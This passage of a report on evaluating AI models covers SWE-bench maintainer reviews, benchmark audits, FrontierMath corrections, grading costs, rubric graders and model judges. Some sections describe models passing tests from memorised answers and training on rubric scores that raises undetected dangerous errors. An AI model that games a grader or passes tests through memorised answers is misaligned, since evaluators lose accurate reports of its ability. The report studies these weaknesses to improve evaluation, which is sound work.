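Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accept 10% of bad ones, the formula from the first section, c = (A − f)/(t − f), puts the share of passing patches that deserve rejection at about 49% instead of 42%. The maintainers might also have recognized some of the human patches, because these were already part of their projects. That would have made the 68% too high and the adjusted scores too low.

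Many of the rejected human patches probably needed only small changes. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and rated 85% of the human patches at least 80% of the way there. When METR used that looser standard instead of the decision to merge, the models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores.

### What the maintainers objected to

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason:

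- Code quality covers wordy code, bad style and failure to follow the project's conventions.
- Breaking other code means that the patch resolves the issue but damages something else.
- A core functionality failure means that the patch has bugs or doesn't resolve the issue at all.

A small "other" group holds rejections without a recorded reason.

If a patch that passed the tests breaks other code or doesn't work, the tests gave it a false pass. A patch rejected for poor style may still be correct by the benchmark's standard. In that case the maintainer is applying an additional standard, much as the experts in the creative-writing study valued different things from the lay judges. The total gap between test passes and maintainer approvals therefore overstates how often the tests are wrong about whether a patch works. It is a better measure of how far the test score exceeds the share of patches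 a project could use.

The mix of reasons for failure changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. With Claude Opus 4, many failures shifted from failed tests to poor code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

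That weakness may have changed GPT-5's rank. METR converted both sets of results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person needs to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5 had the second-longest horizon of the five models when judged by the tests, at 39 minutes, but tied for last when judged by the maintainers' decisions, at 2 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first on both measures, but its horizon fell from 50 minutes to 8. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length, so the drop in rank is suggestive at best.

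Weak evidence also suggests that the gap is growing. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference is not significant at the usual threshold. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, adjusted merge rates rose faster than test scores. The gap itself appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

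METR is cautious about its conclusions because the models had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise the patch. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The reviews weren't quite realistic, because the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. They knew the patches had passed a set of tests, and METR asked them not to penalize patches for lacking new tests, which favored the models.

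The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the results don't show how well current models would do. Joel Becker, a co-author, argued that if AI capabilities double every three to six months, even a tenfold gap closes quickly, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Closing a gap that size would take 10 to 20 months at that pace. But his argument depends on performance by the maintainers' standard doubling as fast as performance on automatic tests, and METR's data are too noisy to establish that.

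### The audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

METR mainly studied patches that had passed, which can show that tests are too lax. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI studied problems that a model had often failed, which can show that tests are too strict. OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500.

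For the new audit, OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%), which is 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The remaining 362 problems probably have fewer tests that reject correct solutions, since o3 solved them reliably, but they may well have tests that accept incorrect ones.

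In 49 of the 138 problems (35.5%), the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem never mentioned, so a correct fix failed if it used another name. In 26 problems (18.8%), the tests covered features that the description left out. One description included only one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three. The other seven problems (5.1%) had various faults.

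These figures seem to conflict with a check by METR. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. But a patch can be wrong even when its test is unfair. METR also didn't choose the 31 patches at random, and they came from only three of the 12 projects.

A model can pass an unfair test more easily if it has seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a new parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning roughly which software version had introduced it. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of certain problems or their official fixes from memory.

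*The SWE-Bench Illusion* adds evidence from outside the company. Given only the issue description, leading models named the file containing the bug with up to 76% accuracy on SWE-bench Verified, but at most 53% on projects not in the benchmark. The models may also be less familiar with those projects in general, so the difference doesn't prove that they had memorized the problems.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified instead of repairing it, so its audit doesn't show how a corrected test would have ranked the models. Scores on the old tests kept rising. On September 1, 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 97%. If all 82 faulty problems were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 problems, so on the same tests it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have guessed the missing requirements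 from the surrounding code or learned the answers in training, and the score doesn't show which.

Other changes to a benchmark can also raise scores. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, and reports there that performance improved significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded the software models use to attempt the problems. Comparing old and new scores therefore requires knowing the versions of both that software and the tests.

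OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it retracted that advice on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. It had carried out another audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final judgment. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own opinions before seeing the automatic analysis.

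| Benchmark and reviewers | Items examined | Faulty items | Share of examined items | Share of whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, engineers | 138 of 500 | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, AI agents and a researcher | 286 of 731 | 200 | 69.9% | 27.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, engineers | 286 of 731 | 249 | 87.1% | 34.1% |

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. The true share could be higher, because nobody gave the 445 unflagged tasks the same scrutiny. It could also be lower, because the engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged and may have found faults where there were none. Including a few sound tasks would have shown how often this happened.

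The engineers most often disagreed with the agents about tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. Such tests inflate scores, while overly strict tests lower them, so readers can't tell from the overall share of broken tasks whether a published score is too high or too low.

The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the engineers are right that only 65.9% of the tasks are sound, at least 14 points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. The agents counted fewer broken tasks, which would make the minimum 8 points. OpenAI's audit doesn't report scores without the broken tasks, so it doesn't show whether removing them would change the models' ranking.

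### FrontierMath before and after correction

Unlike OpenAI, Epoch AI corrected its benchmark and tested models again. In May 2026, it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a human review would follow. Epoch released the corrected version on June 12. According to the change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it repaired 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed 5. In Tier 4, it repaired 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. In total, 147 of the 350 original problems (42%) had errors, with similar rates in Tiers 1–3 (43%) and Tier 4 (38%).

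Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, yet most of these errors had been present since the original release. Expert review before publication is evidently not enough for material this difficult, where checking one answer may take a specialist hours or days.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board, while the ranking of models stayed similar. The formula for open-ended answers predicts this result when errors are spread fairly evenly. A wrong key denies credit to right answers and almost never gives credit to wrong ones, so correcting it will almost never lower a model's score.

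Epoch's newsletter doesn't give the gains for individual models. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), by the marketing and consulting agency Digital Applied, collects figures from other sites and lists GPT-5.5 at about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one. These numbers are rough and come from separate sources, but an increase of about that size is plausible. If 38% of the old problems had been impossible to get right and the rest were typical, a model with a true score of 72.5% would have scored about 45%. The other 10 points could be due to different settings or to chance, since there were fewer than 50 problems.

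The old scores therefore ranked the models' mathematical ability roughly correctly, but they could have been far wrong about how much the models could solve. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model has overtaken the experts, or how many of its apparent errors are real, needs accurate scores more than an accurate ranking.

### Checking the standard

The first check is to grade work that is known to be good. METR checked the maintainers this way, using 47 merged patches. The official solution can't be used to check the tests, because the tests were built around it. All of the human patches in METR's study passed the tests, including those for issues where another valid fix might have failed. The evaluator needs a second correct solution, written by someone who has seen only the problem. If the tests reject it, either they are too strict or the problem leaves something out. To check whether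 the grading is too lenient, the evaluator can add work with a planted error.

The evaluator should also draw random samples from both the passes and the failures. Let S be the observed score, u the share of passes that are wrong and v the share of failures that are right. The corrected score is

S(1 − u) + (1 − S)v

Suppose a model scores 80%, and experts find that 10% of its passes are wrong and 30% of its failures are right. Its corrected score is 72% + 6%, or 78%, which is close to the original even though the test misgraded 14% of the answers. Checking only the failures would have raised the score to 86%, and checking only the passes would have lowered it to 72%. As with rater error rates, the evaluator has to measure u and v separately for each model.

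Experts should be able to contest the key, and a model's answers can help them decide which parts to check. Epoch AI found a wording mistake in one public FrontierMath problem after several models had been giving the right answer to the question as written. That answer was a 12-digit number, which several models are unlikely to reach by luck. Agreement among models is a reason to check the key but not to overrule it, since models can share a mistake.

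Someone who contests only the answers on which their own model lost points will raise its score even if every objection is valid. The experts should therefore work out the answer before they see the key or the model's response, and any change should apply to every model. After the January correction, Epoch regraded stored answers where only the grader had been wrong and reran the leading models where the problem itself had changed. Regrading takes almost no extra work if the old outputs have been kept.

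Some disputes have no clear resolution. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI-written proofs. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, but some proofs were borderline. In such cases the evaluator can calculate the score twice, first counting every borderline answer as right and then counting every one as wrong. If the order of two models changes, the verdicts don't support ranking one above the other.

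## Cost, sample size and coverage of open-ended tasks

Checking an answer key takes expert time, as does almost everything else that makes an evaluation independent. How much an evaluator can check depends mainly on how long each check takes.

### What a verdict costs

Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. About half of the verdicts were correct, so evaluators earned an average of roughly $2.25 for three minutes' work, or $45 an hour. For programs, they paid between $1 and $9, depending on whether the verdict was right and how confident the evaluator was. Si and colleagues paid their reviewers $50 for a review that took 52.5 minutes on average, or $57 an hour.

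In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) estimated that an expert needs 109 minutes to assess a piece of work. At median wages that costs about $86, or $47 an hour, though experts as experienced as the ones they used would probably charge more. Because the hourly rates are so similar, the cost of an assessment depends mostly on how long it takes.

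Waiting for results is far more expensive. Si and colleagues paid 43 researchers $20 an hour for about 4,390 hours of work, plus a $600 bonus each. With 181 reviews at $50 each, the total comes to about $122,600, or $2,850 per idea. That excludes computing costs and anything they paid the 23 researchers who started but didn't finish. Only 7% of the total went to reviews, and the rest went to producing the results.

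| Design | Published cost or effort | Delay | Work it can cover | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters compared with verified answers | Wen and colleagues: $1.50–3 per reading verdict, $1–9 per program | Minutes | Questions with one right answer, programs with tests | Errors and gaps in the key or tests |
| Hindsight ratings | Si and colleagues: about $2,850 per idea | Three months for research ideas, minutes in a simulated shop | Advice and ideas with visible results | Outcomes that nobody observes, and luck |
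| Expert panels | Patwardhan and colleagues: about $86 per assessment | Hours | Most work that has specialists | Errors and tastes that the specialists share |
| Planted errors | McAleese and colleagues: about 50 minutes per program | Hours | Work in which an expert can hide a flaw | Natural errors that differ from the planted ones |
| Sandwiching | Recchia and colleagues: about 20 minutes of research per question | Weeks | Subjects that experts still know better than the model | Non-experts who simply defer to the model |

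Cost per verdict can be misleading because some expenses occur once and others recur with every model. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions with reference answers, which took about an hour each to create and verify. Those roughly 160 hours of work can be reused for any number of models. In *GDPval*, by contrast, experts had to judge each new model's work. Patwardhan and colleagues ran every model three times on 220 tasks and had three experts grade each result, or 1,980 comparisons per model. At $86 per comparison, that would be about $170,000, although the true cost was probably lower because an expert's later comparisons on the same task go faster.

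### How many outputs to judge

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether training has raised the human false positive rate from f₁ to f₂. The usual formula for the number of wrong outputs needed from each version of the model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)]/(f₂ − f₁)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 40% to 50%, n is 7.85 × 0.49/0.01, or about 385. Detecting a rise to 60% would require an n of 94, while detecting a rise to 45% would require about 1,530.

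Wen and colleagues had roughly 100 wrong outputs per version in each setting, which was enough to detect the rises of 18 to 24 points that they found. Assuming independent verdicts, a study of that size would detect a true rise of 10 points only about 30% of the time. Repeating the experiment with a better reward would probably show a smaller effect and so require a larger sample, since finding no rise among 100 wrong outputs would be weak evidence that none occurred.

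The 385 outputs must all be wrong ones. A model that is right half the time must produce 770 outputs to yield that many, and a model that is right 90% of the time must produce 3,850. An answer key makes this affordable, because the evaluator can pick out the wrong outputs automatically and show raters an even mixture of right and wrong ones. Two versions would then need 1,540 verdicts, which would take 77 hours and cost about $3,500 at three minutes and $2.25 each. Without a key, experts would have to check all 3,850 outputs to find the wrong ones, which would cost about $330,000 per version at the *GDPval* rate.

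The formula also assumes that every verdict is independent, but verdicts from one rater tend to resemble each other. If each rater judges m outputs from one model and the correlation between their verdicts is ρ, the effective sample size is the number of verdicts divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten raters, 385 verdicts and a ρ of 0.05, that is about 134 independent verdicts. Having each rater judge equal numbers of outputs from both models removes most of this loss, because a strict rater then lowers both models' scores.

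When raters aren't assigned evenly across outputs, researchers can use a statistical model to try to separate low scores caused by strict raters from low scores caused by bad outputs. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied one to an old OpenAI dataset in which 15 people had rated summaries on seven-point scales. They estimated how strict each rater was and how far each rater avoided the ends of the scale, then adjusted the scores. On raw averages, T5 scored highest among the automatic summarizers. After adjustment, two models trained on human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the human-written summaries.

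That reversal calls for caution because the ranking depends on separate scales being comparable. The researchers could not estimate a joint version of the statistical model, so they fitted it separately for each summarizer. This kind of adjustment also cannot remove an error that all the raters share.

In evaluations of long projects, statistical power depends mainly on the number of projects, and adding reviews hardly helps. In the study by Si and colleagues, human research ideas scored 0.59 points higher than AI ideas on excitement, and individual review scores had a standard deviation of about 1.8. A new study would need between 35 and 145 ideas in each group to detect a gap of that size with the same power. The lower figure applies if reviewers of the same paper disagree as much as reviewers of different papers, and the higher one applies if they agree perfectly. At $2,850 per idea, the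 study would cost between about $200,000 and $830,000.

### Correcting many cheap ratings with a few expert ones

An evaluator can have inexpensive raters judge every output and experts judge a random sample. Suppose crowd workers approve 70% of 2,000 outputs. Experts check a random 200 of the 2,000 and approve 59%, whereas the crowd approved 72% of the same 200. The crowd was 13 points too generous on that sample, so subtracting 13 from its overall 70% gives an estimate that experts would approve 57% of all 2,000. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference because it uses the cheap ratings as predictions of the expert verdicts.

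The same sum can be written as 59% + (70% − 72%). The expert figure drops by 2 points because the crowd's ratings suggest that the 200 outputs happened to be slightly better than the rest.

How much this helps depends on how well the crowd predicts the experts. Count approval as 1 and rejection as 0, and let s_e² be the variance of the expert verdicts and s_d² the variance of the difference between expert and crowd verdicts on the same output. With n expert verdicts among N outputs, the variance of the corrected estimate is

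(1 − n/N) · s_d²/n + s_e²/N

Expert judgments alone would give a variance of s_e²/n, so the correction improves precision only if s_d² is smaller than s_e². Suppose that in the sample of 200, the crowd but not the experts approved 15% of the outputs, and the experts but not the crowd approved 2%. The standard error is then 2.8 points, compared with 3.5 for the expert sample alone. Experts would have to judge about 300 outputs to reach the same precision without the crowd.

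The 2,000 crowd ratings therefore reduce the number of expert verdicts needed by about 100. At $2.25 each, the ratings cost $4,500, while 100 expert verdicts cost $5,000 at the price Si and colleagues paid for a review or $8,600 at the *GDPval* rate. The saving is only $500 in the first case but a worthwhile $4,100 in the second. If the crowd and the experts disagreed on 26% of the outputs or more, the correction would not improve precision. It also wouldn't help if the crowd approved everything, since its ratings would not distinguish good outputs from bad ones. To avoid making the estimate worse, the evaluator can apply only part of the 2-point adjustment, with a weight based on how closely the two sets of verdicts agree.

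The method depends on drawing the expert sample at random from the outputs that the crowd rated. If experts check only the answers that users complained about, they will probably find the crowd much more than 13 points too generous, and the correction will be too large. The evaluator may send experts more of the doubtful cases, but must record each output's chance of selection and weight the verdicts accordingly. As with rater error rates, each model needs its own sample. Because the method treats expert verdicts as true, any errors the experts make carry over into the corrected result.

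A sample of 200 is enough to estimate correctness but too small to detect a 10-point rise in false positives. Detecting that rise takes 385 outputs that the experts rejected, and the sample would contain only about 82.

### Blind comparison of work products

All these calculations depend on someone being able to judge the work. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues collected 1,320 tasks from people in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. A task takes a professional about seven hours and might involve producing a legal memo, a sales forecast or an engineering drawing. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked a model's work against a human's without being told which was which.

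Experts who judged the same work agreed 70.8% of the time. If one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner, that counted as half an agreement. An automatic grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, which seems nearly as good.

Both averages include weak models, whose work is easy to judge, so the figures for the strongest models are more informative. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Two graders who ignored the work and picked GPT-4o's version at random 12.5% of the time would agree on 78% of comparisons, leaving ties aside. For a model that wins half of its comparisons, graders picking at random at that rate would agree only 50% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found lower agreement on the stronger models. Their grader also matched the experts less well on work by capable OpenAI models, possibly because it favoured that work.

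An expert's preference is still a form of approval, though a well-informed one. The graders considered style, layout and appearance as well as correctness. GPT-5 did best on accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.1, which was strongest on presentation, scored highest overall. Graders rated 47.6% of its work at least as good as the human's. A prompt with long formatting instructions that also told GPT-5 to check its work before submitting it raised its win rate by 5 points.

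A win rate also counts a dull report and a dangerous one equally as losses. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker. In about 29% of ratings, they judged it unusable or worse, including about 3% in which they judged it catastrophic. An evaluator who cares about harm needs to know how bad the losses are as well as how often they occur.

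The blinding was imperfect, since responses from OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok's sometimes included its name. The tasks also leave out much of what professionals do, such as talking to colleagues, using a company's own software and finding out what a client wants. When the researchers shortened the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse. The win rates cover only models from 2025 or earlier.

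### Rubrics written by experts

With a rubric, experts write down in advance what a good answer to each question should contain, and a model checks every later answer against the list. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, does this for 5,000 health conversations. Doctors wrote its 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. For a question about chest pain, one criterion might award points for advising the user to call an ambulance, and another might subtract points for suggesting a wait of several days. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

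GPT-4.1 does the grading, and its judgments matched doctors' about as well as doctors' judgments matched each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. This is useful evidence, but only about how well the grader applies criteria that doctors have already written. An error that no criterion mentions won't affect the score.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted errors to test how often this happens. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 model and had another model insert one medical error into each, without reference to the rubric. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, invented studies and failure to send a patient to hospital. Twelve clinical reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, checked 117 pairs of original and altered answers, two reviewers to a pair. In 80.3% of reviews,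 they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

Both versions then went through the benchmark's normal grading. Farrow and colleagues calculated the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting a tie as half, so 0.5 means that the rubric doesn't distinguish between the versions. The result on HealthBench was 0.599, which could arise if the original won 30% of pairs, lost 10% and tied 60%. Ties were the most common outcome, and remained so on HealthBench when the researchers switched to graders from Google and Zhipu AI. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors that the rubrics missed most often, although the clinicians had agreed unanimously that these mattered.

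The newer HealthBench Professional did worse, with a result close to 0.5. It has about two criteria per question in the researchers' data, compared with 11 for HealthBench. HealthBench Professional's creators, Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), report that GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's product for clinicians, outscored specialist physicians who had unlimited time and web access. GPT-5.4 met more of the criteria, but the rubric rarely registers an inserted error, so the scores can't show whether the model made fewer dangerous mistakes than the physicians.

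More specific criteria help if they state the fact that might be wrong. Farrow and colleagues also added a criterion for each of their error types. The grader then caught 90.6% of invented evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors, but it often labeled real studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended. The method also requires knowing in advance which kinds of error to expect.

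Some qualities may be hard to write down. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested about 1,200 concepts used to judge text. One model labelled texts according to a written description of a concept, and a second model tried to reconstruct the description from the labels alone. The researchers then measured whether the two descriptions produced the same labels on new texts. This worked well for simple patterns, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. For concepts such as "comic voice", the results levelled off as the models grew larger, yet people showed moderate to high agreement on 76% of the concepts that models struggled with. The forecast for larger models is an extrapolation, but it suggests that experts can agree on a quality that a model can't reliably grade from a written criterion.

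### Checking claims one by one

An evaluator can look for unexpected errors by splitting an answer into separate claims and checking each against outside evidence. A model extracts the claims, turns each into a search query, and judges whether the results support the claim. The evaluator doesn't have to predict the errors in advance, because the claims to check come from the answer itself.

Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 HealthBench pairs in which the rubric had scored both versions the same. The model extracted the inserted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and marked it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors. It was particularly good at catching wrong doses and invented evidence.

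But it also marked at least one claim as unsupported in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flagged claims may have been o3's mistakes, and others may have been true claims for which the search found no good source. Until experts check a sample of the flagged claims, the 55.3% can't be read as either a false-alarm rate or an error rate. A more carefully chosen medical library might help, but Farrow and colleagues did not test one because of the cost.

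Claim checking also misses errors that aren't in any single sentence. The experiment excluded omissions, because an answer that leaves out a warning makes no false claim about it. Claim checking would also pass statements that are literally true but misleading, and plans whose steps are each reasonable but don't work together.

### Model graders and the return of the shared error

Rubrics, claim checks and automatic comparisons all use a model as the judge, so the model's own knowledge limits which errors it can catch. To measure this limit, Krumdick and colleagues collected 1,200 answers from six models to their finance questions and to 40 corrected questions on mathematics and reasoning. Three people marked each answer right or wrong, with financial professionals marking the finance questions. Five of the models then acted as judges, picking the correct answer from pairs with one right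 and one wrong. The table gives each judge's agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Questions it could answer, no reference | Same questions, expert reference | Questions it couldn't answer, no reference | Same questions, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
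| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, the judges agreed with experts much less on questions they couldn't answer themselves. A correct reference restored most of the agreement, so the main problem was that the judges didn't know the answer, rather than that these questions were harder to grade. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference on questions it had got wrong, its kappa fell to 0.16.

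Reference answers must be correct, but people don't have to write them. GPT-4o answers that experts had verified worked nearly as well as human ones. Unverified references are risky. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers that came with the mathematics and reasoning questions were wrong or badly reasoned. The judges in this study are old, and current models could answer many more of the questions, so the same weakness would appear on harder questions, which are the ones evaluators now need to grade.

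If the judge also supplies the training reward, the errors it misses go unpenalized in training and undetected in evaluation. Suppose a model gives short answers to a medical question half of the time and long ones otherwise. Short answers earn 60% of the rubric's points and contain a dangerous error 5% of the time. Long answers earn 80% because they cover more criteria, but contain a dangerous error 15% of the time. The rubric has no criterion for these errors. In the idealized solution for RLHF, with rewards of 0.6 and 0.8 multiplied by β = 10, training raises the share of long answers from 50% to 88%. The average score rises from 70% to 78%, but the share of answers with a dangerous error also rises, from 10% to 14%.

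Grading the trained model with the same rubric would show only the improvement. Using a different grader model wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it would apply the same criteria. Developers already train on rubric scores, and Farrow and colleagues cite an experiment in which this made answers more complete but less factual. Finding such errors requires evidence that the reward left out, such as claims checked against outside sources or a random sample read by experts. Just as it corrects crowd ratings, the expert sample can also correct the rubric scores, which cost almost nothing to collect.

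### When experts disagree about quality

Some disagreement comes from the evaluator's question. In Farrow and colleagues' study, the two clinical reviewers gave the same verdict on 69.2% of the pairs. Most of the disagreements concerned four kinds of error, such as overconfidence and sending a patient to hospital unnecessarily, which can be bad without changing the treatment. Excluding these raised agreement to 84%. Asking separately about accuracy, harm and unnecessary treatment would probably have settled some of the remaining cases.

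Evaluators sometimes drop disputed items. Krumdick and colleagues excluded the 14% of answers on which their annotators reached no clear verdict. That is reasonable for testing judges, but the agreement figures then apply only to clear cases. A model that was right on 70% of the clear answers could score anywhere from 60% to 74% on the full set, depending on how many of the disputed answers were right.

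Whether adding experts helps depends on why they disagree. Ignoring ties, the 71% agreement in *GDPval* could arise in at least two ways. One piece of work in every pair may be better, with each expert independently recognizing it 82% of the time. A majority of three experts would then pick the better piece in 92% of pairs. Alternatively, experts may always agree on 42% of pairs and split evenly on the other 58% because they value different things. A majority vote on those 58% would depend only on who was asked.

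Three verdicts per pair can't distinguish these possibilities, since the vote would be unanimous 56% of the time under either one. Verdicts from ten or more experts on a few dozen pairs would show the difference. With ten experts, most votes should split around eight to two if one piece really is better each time, whereas if tastes differ, some votes should be unanimous and many others close to five to five.

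When experts are evenly divided on a piece of work, it has no gold label. An evaluator can still report what share of experts would accept the work and what reasons they gave. The evaluator needs to count factual errors separately, because experts who disagree about a report's quality can still agree that a figure in it is wrong.
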